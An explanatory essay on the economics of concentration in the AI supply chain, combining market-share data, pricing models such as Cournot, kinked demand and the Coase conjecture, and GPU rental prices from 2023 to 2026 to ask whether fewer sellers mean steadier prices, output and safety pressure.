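# Does concentrated control of AI compute and models stabilise prices, output and competitive pressure?

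## What is the claim, and who controls AI compute and models today?

Modern AI depends on a few companies at each stage of production. One firm makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A handful of others design the circuits, fabricate the processors and make the memory. A few cloud companies put the chips in data centres and rent them out, and a small group of developers uses them to train the leading models. The chips, data centres and electricity are together called compute. Economists usually regard control by so few sellers as a problem, but there is an argument that it could also be useful in AI, because a company that does not fear losing its customers soon has less reason to hurry.

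The strongest form of the argument is that concentration protects a developer from quickly losing customers to rivals. The developer can then hold its prices without matching every price cut. It knows roughly what it will sell in three years, so it can order chips and build data centres on that timescale. It also bears more of the harm it causes. If an AI accident frightened customers away from the whole industry and cost $100 billion in sales, a monopolist would lose ten times as much as a developer with a tenth of the market, and so has ten times the financial reason to take care. Vipra and Korinek (2023) set out the safety part of the case in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. Competition may lead developers to skimp on safety research, in which case a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be preferable because society would gain time to understand and regulate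 coming advances in AI.

The argument depends heavily on the company being "responsible", and protection from rivals doesn't make it so. The accident example is also limited, because concentration makes the monopolist bear the lost sales that would otherwise fall on its rivals, but doesn't make it bear the injuries to people who never bought anything from it. In a catastrophe, most of the damage would fall on the public.

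Vipra and Korinek also give the standard argument against monopoly, that a profit-seeking firm without rivals sells less, at a higher price, than would serve society best. Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Who will provide AI to the world?*, add two more harms, poorer quality and fragility. If an industry relies on two or three models, one malfunction spreads widely, and customers with no alternative cannot force a quick repair. Vipra and Korinek point out that monopoly could make AI less safe rather than safer, because monopoly profits pay for larger training runs and may bring dangerous capabilities sooner. They note, however, that restricted supply, normally a drawback of monopoly, can be a benefit when a product harms people other than its buyers and sellers. They recommended keeping the market open to entrants and regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities.

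### Three kinds of stability

"Stability" could refer to prices, to output and access, or to the pressure on safety. Each has both a level and a degree of variation over time.

A stable price can still be high. If a chip rents for $10 an hour all year, its price is perfectly stable, but customers would be better off every day with a price that swings between $2 and $4. Market power is the ability to keep price profitably above the cost of supplying one more unit, so it concerns the level of prices, not their stability. Someone can therefore accept the whole standard case against monopoly and still believe that monopoly prices are steady.

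For output and access, the level is how much computing or model use sellers supply, and to whom. The variation is shortages, outages and sudden refusals to supply. Vipra and Korinek worry particularly about refusals, because a developer that starts competing with its own business customers may gain by cutting them off.

Safety pressure is how strongly rivalry pushes developers to spend less on safety, or release sooner, than they would if they all decided together. It can be strong or weak on average, and it can also come in bursts. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) observed that OpenAI repeatedly released updates shortly after a competitor's model had displaced its own at the top of a public ranking, as Google DeepMind's did in August 2024. This is evidence about the timing of releases, but it doesn't show whether anyone dropped a safety test to meet the date.

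An arrangement can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a single chip seller that rations its product may keep its price flat for years while half of its would-be customers get none.

### The supply chain, from lithography to distribution

Chipmaking begins with lithography, in which a machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced AI chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders* (2026) describes the Dutch company ASML as their only provider.

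Foundries then fabricate chips to other companies' designs. In the second quarter of 2026 the Taiwanese foundry TSMC took 72.5 percent of world foundry revenue, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung followed with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC with 5.4. Counterpoint Research (2026) puts TSMC's share of the "pure-play" foundry market at 73 percent. TSMC's share has been growing. It was 64.4 percent in 2024 and 69.9 percent in 2025, according to TrendForce's annual figures, reported by Chang and Huang in *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). These revenue shares cover all kinds of chips, including parts for phones and televisions. TSMC's share is probably even higher for the advanced processes that AI chips use, since several of the other foundries in the ranking work mostly with older ones.

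AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. Three firms share the HBM market. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) estimates their revenue shares in the second quarter of 2026 at 50 percent for SK hynix, 33 for Samsung and 18 for the American firm Micron (the total is 101 because of rounding). Shaik's *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026* (2026) attributes the Samsung figure to Counterpoint. Samsung gained twelve points in one quarter, so the ranking can shift quickly even when the same three firms hold the market. In DRAM, the wider category of working memory, Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports Counterpoint's revenue shares for the same quarter as 39 percent for Samsung, 26 for SK hynix, 25 for Micron and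 7 for the Chinese firm CXMT.

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, though the figures here are weaker. Gizmodo puts its share of the market for AI graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) at 90 percent, a round number given without a method. Korinek and Vipra cite a February 2024 estimate by the bank Wells Fargo that puts Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs at 98 percent. Neither figure covers the processors that Google designs for itself or those that Amazon and Microsoft have been developing, so Nvidia's share of all AI computing is lower than its share of GPUs.

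Amazon, Microsoft and Google are also the leading cloud companies. Their shares of cloud revenue are a poor guide to their shares of AI compute, because cloud revenue includes web hosting and storage as well as chips rented for training.

In model development, Korinek and Vipra listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as the top four in November 2024, ranked by how often users preferred their models' answers. Meta was a little behind with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The same paper's revenue shares date from the end of 2023, when OpenAI took 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 and Google 7. These older figures are now useful mainly as evidence about distribution, the last stage of the supply chain. Microsoft was selling services built on OpenAI's GPT-4, so OpenAI's technology was behind 69 percent of spending, including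 Microsoft's share. Google and Microsoft have since built models into their office software, and Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj point out in *Old Moats for New Models* that the owner of a web browser could make its own model the default, as browser owners already do with search engines.

The AI supply chain has fewer firms at the hardware end than at the developer end. Market power is greatest among the firms that sell machines, wafers and processors, while the rivalry over release dates is among developers. Any protection from competition that TSMC or Nvidia enjoys does not extend to developers, so OpenAI still has to respond to Google.

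### What a concentration index leaves out

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight than their share alone would. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 3.3 in the four-firm example.

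Applied to the shares above, the arithmetic comes out as follows.

| Layer and date | Shares used (percent) | Index | Equal-sized firms | Source of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography, 2026 | ASML 100 | 10,000 | 1 | RTÉ |
| Chip fabrication, Q2 2026 | TSMC 72.5, Samsung 5.9, SMIC 5.4, smaller firms | about 5,350 | 1.9 | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory, Q2 2026 | SK hynix 50, Samsung 33, Micron 18 | about 3,900 | 2.6 | EconoTimes |
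| All DRAM, Q2 2026 | Samsung 39, SK hynix 26, Micron 25, CXMT 7 | about 2,870 | 3.5 | Herald Business |
| AI graphics processors, undated | Nvidia about 90 | at least 8,100 | at most 1.2 | Gizmodo |
| Spending on generative AI, end of 2023 | OpenAI 39, Microsoft 30, Google 7, others | at least 2,470 | at most 4 | Korinek and Vipra |

A concentration score is based on last quarter's sales, so it does not measure the threat of entry. CXMT contributes 49 points to the DRAM index, under 2 percent of the total, but incumbents setting prices today have to consider its expansion. Herald Business reports that the company nearly doubled its share in a year and is pursuing a second Beijing factory, which should bring its capacity to around 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's present 650,000 to 700,000.

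The index misses open-weight models for a different reason, which is that nobody pays to download them. Meta's Llama had no share of model revenue in 2023, but a free model limits what anyone can charge for a paid one of similar quality. This limit does not apply to compute, because whoever downloads the model still needs hardware to run it. Free weights can therefore reduce developers' margins and add to chipmakers' sales.

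The index also treats firms as independent when they may not be. OpenAI and Microsoft add 2,421 points to the 2023 spending index if counted separately, but 4,761 if counted as one firm with 69 percent of spending. The right figure lay somewhere between the two, because Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider, but was also developing competing models. Korinek and Vipra thought Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI.

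Their list of such ties, from late 2024, covers most of the field. Nvidia had also invested in OpenAI. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Amazon had both invested in Anthropic, so Alphabet owned one leading developer outright and part of another. Microsoft and Nvidia both held stakes in the French developer Mistral. An investor that profits from a rival's sales has less to gain by undercutting it, and a supplier that owns part of one customer has a motive to favour it over the others. OpenAI asked investors in its October 2024 funding round, including Nvidia, not to back its competitors. Some deals had the effect of a takeover without a change of ownership. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence.

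### Why the market concentrates, and why several developers remain

A frontier model is expensive to train but comparatively cheap to run for each additional user. If training costs F, serving each unit costs c, and the developer sells q units, the average cost is F/q + c. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra. They also cite OpenAI's late-2024 price for GPT-4o, $10 per million tokens (fragments of text), which they took to be close to the cost of serving. If we combine these figures for illustration, a developer that sells a trillion tokens has a training cost of $130 per million tokens and an average cost of $140. At a hundred trillion tokens, the training cost falls to $1.30 per million and the average to $11.30. A small seller can't match the large one's price without losing money. The large seller also spreads its training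 cost over many markets, because the same model can edit prose, check code and plan holidays.

Yet by many observers' account, the leading developers in late 2024 were charging barely enough to cover the cost of serving their models. Prices that low never repay the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early years of digital platforms, when many entrants lost money until a shake-out left one or two survivors earning monopoly profits. How many AI developers survive depends on how fast training costs grow relative to profits. Suppose the market yields $10 billion a year before training costs, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $2 billion a year. The market can then support five developers. If the cost triples while the yield doubles, it can support three. Spending on compute for frontier systems had been roughly tripling each year, but expected profits were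 rising as well, and Korinek and Vipra declined to say which would grow faster.

They reported that the field had widened. In September 2023 they had described a market with one clear technological leader. Fourteen months later, sixteen developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and users preferred the top-ranked model to the second in only about 55 percent of comparisons. xAI had gone from its founding to the top three in 17 months. Several things helped competitors catch up. One ChatGPT user gains little when another signs up, so the network effects that entrench a social media platform are weak. Extra user data brings diminishing returns. Skilled staff also leave to start their own companies, as Hopkins and colleagues noted of the founders of Anthropic, Cohere and Adept.

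Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the spread of know-how will keep the market open. They draw on the economist David Teece, who argued that innovators keep their profits by controlling either the knowledge itself or the complementary assets, meaning whatever else it takes to bring an invention to customers. In insulin, one of their examples, the formulation patents expired more than two decades ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate through brand and distribution. In AI, the assets include private data, the capacity to serve millions of users and above all compute. At retail prices, the 350,000 Nvidia processors that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 would have cost about $10 billion. xAI reached the frontier quickly, but its founder had a fortune and a social network's data, which fits this account. Azoulay and colleagues also list safety expertise, so strict safety standards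 could protect incumbents as well as the public. In their view, governments might preserve competition by breaking up control of these assets or forcing their owners to share them, but they expect strong political opposition. They think the best hope may be a "rogue" technology giant that gives its models away to weaken its rivals. Meta was doing this when they wrote, but they were not confident that it would continue.

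Korinek and Vipra describe another force that could leave one developer where several now compete at the top. A developer with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster, and if progress does not become harder too quickly, its lead keeps growing until it has the market to itself. That developer would have the protection the claim relies on. But it would first have to beat its rivals, and every developer that expects the winner to take the whole market has a reason to hurry now.

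## In theory, do fewer sellers mean steadier prices?

A monopolist charges more than competing sellers would, but its price is not necessarily steadier. Whether the price moves less depends on what disturbs the market.

Suppose demand for computing is P = a − Q, where P is the price, Q is the number of units buyers take, and a is the price at which nobody buys. Let a be 100 and let each unit cost 20 to supply. Competing sellers undercut one another until the price falls to cost, so they charge 20 and sell 80 units. A monopolist maximises its profit, (P − 20) × Q, by selling 40 units at 60, which earns it 1,600. In general, if each unit costs c, the monopoly price is (a + c)/2, halfway between c and a.

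### Cost shocks and demand shocks

If the unit cost rises from 20 to 30, competing sellers have no margin to absorb the increase, so they raise their price by the full 10. The monopolist raises its price by only 5, from 60 to 65, because each price increase loses it some profitable sales. In this example, pass-through, the share of a cost change that reaches buyers, is 100 percent under competition and 50 percent under monopoly.

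If the cost returns to 20 and demand grows, so that a rises to 120, competing sellers can supply the extra units at 20 each and their price doesn't move. The monopolist's price rises to 70. In this example, a monopolist's price moves less than competing sellers' prices when costs change, but more when demand changes. If demand for AI computing is less predictable than the cost of making a chip, a chip monopoly would make prices less steady.

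With a few sellers, the result falls in between. In the standard Cournot model, n identical sellers each choose how much to supply, taking the others' output as given, and the price is (a + nc)/(n + 1). Two sellers charge about 47 and pass on two-thirds of a cost increase and one-third of a rise in a. Four sellers charge 36 and pass on four-fifths of a cost increase and one-fifth of a rise in a. A merger reduces the number of sellers, so it makes the price less sensitive to cost and more sensitive to demand.

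All of this assumes that demand is a straight line. If instead a 1 percent price increase always loses a seller about 2 percent of its sales, a monopolist charges twice its unit cost. When that cost rises from 20 to 30, its price rises from 40 to 60, twice the increase under competition. Doubling the number of buyers does not change its price. Both results reverse those for straight-line demand, so anyone relying on monopoly to soften cost increases first has to measure how buyers of AI computing respond to price.

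### When capacity is short

Competing sellers held their price at 20 through the rise in demand because they could supply as much as buyers wanted. Suppliers of AI computing often can't, because choosing a site, securing power and building a data centre can take years, as The Next Web's *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (2026) reports. So we return to the straight line and assume that the industry can supply at most 40 units, whoever owns the equipment.

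Competing sellers can no longer push the price down to 20, because at that price buyers want 80 units. The price has to rise to 60 before buyers want only 40. The monopolist was already selling 40 units at 60. When a rises to 120, the price goes to 80 in both cases.

| Market | Starting price | Cost rises to 30 | a rises to 120 | a falls to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, ample capacity | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
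| Two sellers, ample capacity | 47 | 53 | 53 | 40 |
| Monopoly, ample capacity | 60 | 65 | 70 | 50 |
| Competition, 40 units at most | 60 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Monopoly, 40 units at most | 60 | 65 | 80 | 50 |

When capacity is short, scarcity sets the price regardless of who owns the capacity. Breaking up the cloud companies would not lower the rental price of a chip during a shortage, and merging them would raise it only if the merged company left some chips idle. A monopolist leaves capacity idle when demand falls. When a is 80, it sells only 30 of its 40 units at a price of 50, while competing owners sell all 40 and the price drops to 40. So a monopolist could steady prices in a slump, though it would not do so in a boom.

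During a shortage, how far the price falls depends on who decides on new capacity. Suppose a is still 120, and each new unit of capacity costs 10 per period on top of the running cost of 20. Competing firms keep building as long as the price is above 30, so capacity grows from 40 units to 90 and the price falls from 80 to 30. A monopolist stops once another unit would add less than 30 to its revenue, so it builds only 5 units and the price falls to 75. The monopolist's price is much steadier, but only because the monopolist barely relieves the shortage.

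One argument for monopoly is that competing firms can lose money by overbuilding. If demand fell back to a = 80 after these firms had built their 90 units, they would cut the price to the running cost of 20 and never recover what they had spent on the equipment. Firms that foresee this may build less, or ask customers for long contracts first. Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing* lists such an overbuild among the risks for companies that lease AI chips, since it would lower the value of capacity they had already committed to pay for.

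In the AI supply chain, the company with market power is often not the one that decides on capacity. Nvidia can order more wafers, but it relies on the foundries to build the factories that make them. Pinsent Masons note that it faces the same production limits whether its customers buy or lease. TSMC and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory therefore affect how long a chip shortage lasts more than the number of cloud companies does.

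### Kinked demand and rigid prices

In the example, sellers change their prices as soon as conditions change, but real sellers often wait. In 1935 Gardiner Means reported that prices were more rigid in concentrated industries than in others. In 1939 Sweezy, and separately Hall and Hitch, described what became the best-known explanation, the kinked demand curve. Each firm in an oligopoly expects its rivals to match a price cut but to ignore a price increase. It therefore expects to win few customers by cutting its price and to lose many by raising it, so it leaves its price alone.

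Adapting the example shows how strong the effect might be. Two firms each sell 20 units at a price of 60. If one cuts its price, the other follows, and they share the new customers. If one raises its price, the other keeps its price at 60, and suppose the first then loses two units for every 1 it adds to its price. A cut then raises profit only if unit cost is below 20, and an increase does so only if unit cost is above 50. Unit cost could therefore rise from 20 to 50 without changing the price, whereas a monopolist would raise its price from 60 to 75.

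The theory explains why a price stays where it is but not how it got there. The same expectations could hold a price at 40 or at 55. Maskin and Tirole gave the idea a more rigorous basis in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*. They modelled two firms that take turns to set prices, and found that a kink at the monopoly price is the only symmetric outcome that the firms would not want to renegotiate. But their model has other equilibria, including Edgeworth cycles, in which the firms undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price and the undercutting starts again. The same two firms, with the same costs and customers, can therefore have a steady price or one that keeps cycling. Cartels also risk price wars, which *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) attributes to the greater temptation to undercut when demand is high.

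Stigler (1947), in *The Kinky Oligopoly Demand Curve and Rigid Prices*, tested whether kinked demand makes oligopoly prices rigid. A monopolist has no rivals to match its price cuts, so its demand has no kink, and its prices should change more often than an oligopoly's if the theory is right. Monopoly prices changed less often in his counts for June 1929 to May 1937, which Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) give in *The Relative Rigidity of Monopoly Pricing*. The monopoly price of nickel never changed, and that of aluminium changed twice. Of 19 products supplied by a few firms, only sulphur had fewer than four price changes, and half had more than ten.

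Bradfield (2007), in *The Kinked Demand Curve with a Conjectural Hitch*, objects that Stigler tested a claim Sweezy hadn't made. Sweezy mentioned rigid prices only at the end of his article and left the subject for later, and Hall and Hitch treated unstable prices as one of their two main cases. Bradfield adds that in a recession a firm may expect its rivals to follow a price increase, since they all want to recover lost profits, so prices can rise as demand falls. He seems right about what Sweezy wrote, but his defence doesn't support the claim that oligopoly steadies prices, because on his reading the kink can produce sudden increases as well as long periods of stable prices.

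Two monopolies are a very small sample, but most of the later studies that Rotemberg and Saloner collected agree with Stigler. Simon found that business magazines with more competitors changed their advertising rates in more years. Primeaux and Bomball compared 17 electricity duopolies with 22 monopolies between 1959 and 1970. Each duopolist changed its prices for small users two or three times as often as a monopolist did, and its prices for large users about one and a half times as often. Primeaux and Smith, however, found no clear difference among 88 drugs. Rotemberg and Saloner suggest that the drug monopolists may have been adjusting their prices ahead of the competition they expected when their patents ran out.

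Rotemberg and Saloner's own explanation is that changing a price has a cost, in printed lists, annoyed customers or permission from a regulator, and that a monopolist gains less from the change than competing firms do. They use the same straight-line demand as the example here. When cost rises from 20 to 30, a monopolist earns 1,200 if it keeps its price at 60 and 1,225 if it moves to 65, a gain of 25. Two competing firms that keep their price at 20 sell 80 units between them at a loss of 10 per unit, so each loses 400. If only one raises its price, the other loses 800. If changing a price costs 100, the competing firms raise theirs but the monopolist does not. This version of the model is extreme, because competing firms that earn no profit can never pay for a price change. But Rotemberg and Saloner show that the result holds when the two products differ, provided that customers switch between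 them readily enough.

Counting price changes doesn't measure their size. A price that holds for two years and then rises by 50% looks very rigid in Stigler's count, but a customer whose contract comes up for renewal just after the rise has to pay the whole increase at once.

### How long real prices stay put

Stigler used a government index of wholesale prices, whereas Carlton (1986), in *The Rigidity of Prices*, looked at what individual buyers had paid. Carlton found that in many transactions the price stayed the same for more than a year, and that prices were more rigid in more concentrated industries. For several products, different buyers' prices also moved with little relation to one another, which makes it hard to speak of one market price. A later study of more than 4,000 American manufactured goods, *Durability versus concentration as an explanation for price inflexibility*, reproduced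 Carlton's results with data from the 1980s and early 1990s. It found that concentration and product durability both help to explain which prices are rigid. AI chips are highly durable, and the industry that makes them is highly concentrated.

This is the best evidence that concentrated industries have steady prices, but Carlton's interpretation makes it less reassuring. He took long spells of unchanged prices as a sign that sellers were rationing their goods in other ways, and in *Modeling Price Rigidity or Predicting the Quality of the Good* he showed that delivery times help balance supply and demand, a role textbooks assign to price. Suppose the monopolist in the example has 40 units of capacity and keeps its price at 60 after demand has risen to a = 120. Buyers now want 60 units, so orders for 20 units go unfilled and join a waiting list.

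It also gives a windfall to the buyers served first. A buyer that gets a unit at 60 can charge as much rent for it as if it had cost 80. SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* describes something similar in AI hardware, where Nvidia and TSMC had barely changed their prices while the cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chip for a year had risen 40 percent from its low in October 2025. Prices can therefore be steady at a concentrated stage of the supply chain but unsteady at the next.

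### The Coase conjecture

The analysis so far treats computing as something buyers use up and buy again, but a chip lasts for years. Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, was the first to set out a problem that durability creates for a monopolist, using the example of a person who owned all the land in the United States.

Suppose the demand line shows what buyers would pay to own a chip permanently. The monopolist sells 40 chips at 60. Many of the remaining buyers value a chip at less than 60 but more than the 20 it costs to make, so the monopolist now does best to cut its price to 40 and sell 20 more. It then cuts the price to 30, then to 25, and so on towards 20. But buyers can foresee these cuts. A buyer who values a chip at 62 gains 2 by buying at 60 and 22 by waiting to buy at 40. If the cuts come quickly, hardly anyone buys at 60, and the monopolist has to start close to 20. Coase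 conjectured that the monopolist would charge about the competitive price from the start because it competes with its own future sales.

If Coase was right, a chip monopolist's price would move like a competitive price, changing one for one with cost and not responding to demand until capacity ran out. Groseclose and Tabarrok tested the conjecture on electronic books, which never wear out and cost almost nothing to copy. They used the prices of out-of-copyright titles as a measure of cost. *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reports that prices started well above cost, sales continued for many periods, and prices did not fall steadily. Tabarrok thinks publishers commit themselves to not cutting prices. Groseclose prefers a model by Board and Pycia in which buyers who find the price too high do something else and never come back, so few customers would be left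 to respond to a later price cut. That model fits a reader choosing a novel better than a cloud company, which may buy Google's chips one year and Nvidia's the next.

The cost of capacity gives a better reason to doubt the conjecture for chips. McAfee and Wiseman (2008), in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, point out that selling to everyone at once takes an enormous factory that then stands idle. If capacity costs anything, the monopolist won't build that factory. Buyers know this and expect prices to fall slowly, so they have less reason to wait. In the model, the monopolist keeps at least 29.8 percent of the ordinary monopoly profit, which would be about 477 of the 1,600 in the example. Chip buyers who know that the foundries are full have even less reason to expect many cheap chips next month.

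A better chip next year gives buyers a reason to wait or to pay less now. If a chip would earn its owner 20 a year for five years, but a new model cuts its earnings to 10 a year after the first, it is worth 60 today instead of 100 (ignoring interest). However, the new model also brings old customers back, so the monopolist never runs out of people who will pay a high price. *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture* makes the related point in its title that the conjecture applies less to products that lose their value faster. If chips lasted only a year, the monopolist would face fresh demand every year and could charge a high price each time.

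Sources disagree about how fast AI chips lose value. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* expresses doubt that there are enough buyers for the older chips that yearly releases push onto the resale market. But Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has a contract running into 2029 for Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Older chips stay in demand partly because newer ones can't go into older halls. A cabinet of Nvidia's recent chips needs liquid cooling and draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, while an older hall was designed for about 20 per cabinet. Customers renewing rentals of Nvidia's Hopper chips have agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). Coase's buyers wait for prices to fall, but these prices rose. The rise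 doesn't refute Coase, because he assumed that demand stays the same and that the seller can supply everyone.

Coase's monopolist can also avoid this problem by leasing its chips. A seller that later cuts its price hurts its earlier customers, but a monopolist that leases still owns the chips. If it lowers the rent to attract more customers, it loses income on every chip it has already leased, so it has a reason to keep rents up. EconPort (2006) explains that this is why a monopolist of a durable good earns more by renting than by selling.

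Nvidia has moved part of the way towards leasing. In August 2026 it announced a $500 billion arrangement with financial firms, in which investment vehicles buy its chips and lease them out. Nvidia still sells the chips, but Pinsent Masons report that it guarantees they will keep at least 25 percent of their original value throughout the lease. If Nvidia flooded the market and the value of a $40,000 chip fell to $6,000, it would bear the first losses below the $10,000 floor. The Next Web described another scheme in July, in which Nvidia sells chips to smaller cloud companies and takes a share of the rent they earn. Both schemes give Nvidia a financial reason to keep old chips valuable. As more of its business moves onto such terms, its pricing should become more like that of the ordinary monopolist in the example, who keeps the price high and raises it when demand grows.

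## What have prices for AI computing and AI models done?

Between 2023 and late 2025, the cost of renting an AI chip fell by more than half. It then rose through most of 2026, while memory chips became several times more expensive and the price of using AI models fell. One company dominates chip design, while dozens rent out chips, so comparing prices across these markets is a rough test of whether prices are steadier when there are fewer sellers.

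### Renting a chip by the hour

Cloud companies usually quote a rent per chip per hour. The best price records cover three Nvidia chips: the H100, which began shipping in 2022, the H200, which followed in 2024, and the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation. Besides Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the providers include "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius whose main business is renting out AI chips.

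In 2023 H100s were so scarce that providers asked $4 an hour or more and pushed customers to commit for three to five years, usually with at least half the money in advance. According to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, start-ups building image generators accepted such terms to get to the front of the queue for a new cluster. The older providers had seen rents for graphics chips soar and collapse before, during the cryptocurrency boom, and a long lease passed the risk of another collapse to the customer. By 2024 they were asking about $2.85 for similar leases. Amazon cut its H100 price by a reported 44 percent in June 2025, and in October 2025 a one-year contract cost as little as $1.70. A customer who had signed for five years at $4 was then paying more than twice the going rate.

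The $1.70 figure comes from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on the research firm's monthly survey of more than 100 providers and customers. The one-year H100 rent then rose 38 percent in five months, to $2.35 by March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling, because Blackwell chips were arriving and did the same work more cheaply. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before late summer.

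Rents for newer chips moved faster. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, cites an index from the data company Ornn in which the B200's rent rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. Every major model launch since September 2025 came just before or during a jump in the B200's rent, which suggests that demand was driving the increases, although a handful of launches is limited evidence.

By autumn, list prices were rising too. Nebius raised its prices on 1 October by 17 percent for the H100, 20 percent for the H200 and 19 percent for the B200, according to a customer notice described by Asianet Newsable (2026). *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon's price for H100s reserved in blocks rose 15 percent between August and October.

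Reports disagree about how much rents rose over the year as a whole. Asianet Newsable gives the H200's rise from January to late October as 160 percent, whereas iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143 percent. Both cite charts of Ornn's data published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The original post, *Charts of the Week* (Sternstein, 2026), gives 143 percent as the largest gap between a chip's actual rent and the rent it would have reached by losing value in a straight line over six years. Suppose a chip rented for $4 when new. After three years the line is at $2, so a rent of $3 is 50 percent above the line even though it has fallen by a quarter. iXBT seems to have mistaken these gaps for increases. The better figures for the rise since January are therefore 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the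 H100.

Part of that rise was a recovery. If iXBT read the path of prices correctly, the H100 and B200 dropped to about 23 percent below their January level during the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis' one-year contract prices were rising. Sternstein also concedes that the H100 and the older A100 have spent more time below the six-year line than above it. a16z has a financial interest, since its crypto arm has invested in Ornn. *Investing in Ornn* describes the company's plans for futures contracts on computing, which are useful to customers only if rents are hard to predict.

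Another data company, Silicon Data, shows a smaller rise in rents for the newest chips. 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reports that Silicon Data's figure for the H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August, while its figure for the B200 rose only from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. In early March, Ornn's B200 index was less than half of Silicon Data's January level. So the B200's rent either more than doubled in 2026 or rose by less than a fifth by August, depending on whose customers and contracts the index covers.

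Rental prices for the same chip differ even within a single month. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed rentals with the rates that 34 providers advertised. SMM's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reports a Beijing customer's monthly bid for a server, or about $2.30 per chip-hour if the server holds eight chips.

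| Kind of H100 price, October 2026 | Dollars per chip-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bid from a customer in Beijing | about 2.30 | SMM |
| Completed neocloud rentals | 2.74 | EconoTimes |
| Median advertised rate | 3.53 | EconoTimes |
| Nebius list price | 4.50 | Asianet Newsable |
| Amazon, reserved in blocks | 5.97 | Westenberg |

Amazon's customers pay more than twice as much as the average neocloud customer for the same chip. Some of the difference is a charge for flexibility, because providers charge less per hour to customers who commit for a year. Since prices vary this much by provider and contract, a series that combines a 2023 lease, a 2025 contract and a 2026 list price will misstate the size of the swings. The rise from $1.70 to $2.35 reported by SemiAnalysis is safer evidence because both prices are for one-year contracts.

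### The price cuts of November 2026

In late November the rocket company SpaceX, which also rents out large AI data centres, cut its rates for short-term rentals of small groups of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) takes these figures from a SemiAnalysis note to clients. According to the note, Anthropic might also let a lease on about 50,000 H200s lapse, though neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had confirmed this. SpaceX was already offering those chips to others for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. That was 23 percent below that week's H200 rental price, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*.

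Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that rents were still rising for large clusters built for training but falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips (IT之家, *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*, 2026). Musk was looking for tenants, so he had an obvious reason to play down a slump. But analysts at New Street Research, whom CafeF also cites, did not see a collapse either. They thought SpaceX was bringing small customers' rates into line with what Anthropic and Google already paid.

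A few other signs suggested slack in the market. CafeF reports that new American restrictions on chip exports had left spare capacity in some markets, particularly in Asia. On 3 December the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* showed 24 of its 82 listings at least 20 percent below their 90-day median, though many of those were for smaller graphics cards. Small, short rentals had clearly become cheaper, but the large contracts, which account for most of the money, may not have.

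### Many sellers of rentals, one main seller of chips

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers, so chip rental is by far the least concentrated stage of the supply chain. The rental market behaved much as the model of competing sellers predicts. Until late 2025, providers had plenty of chips and worried most about leaving them idle, so they undercut one another. Once demand outgrew the stock of chips, scarcity set the price. SemiAnalysis reports that providers could then insist on longer contracts, larger prepayments and start dates that suited them. One would expect such terms from a seller with market power, but there were still dozens of sellers.

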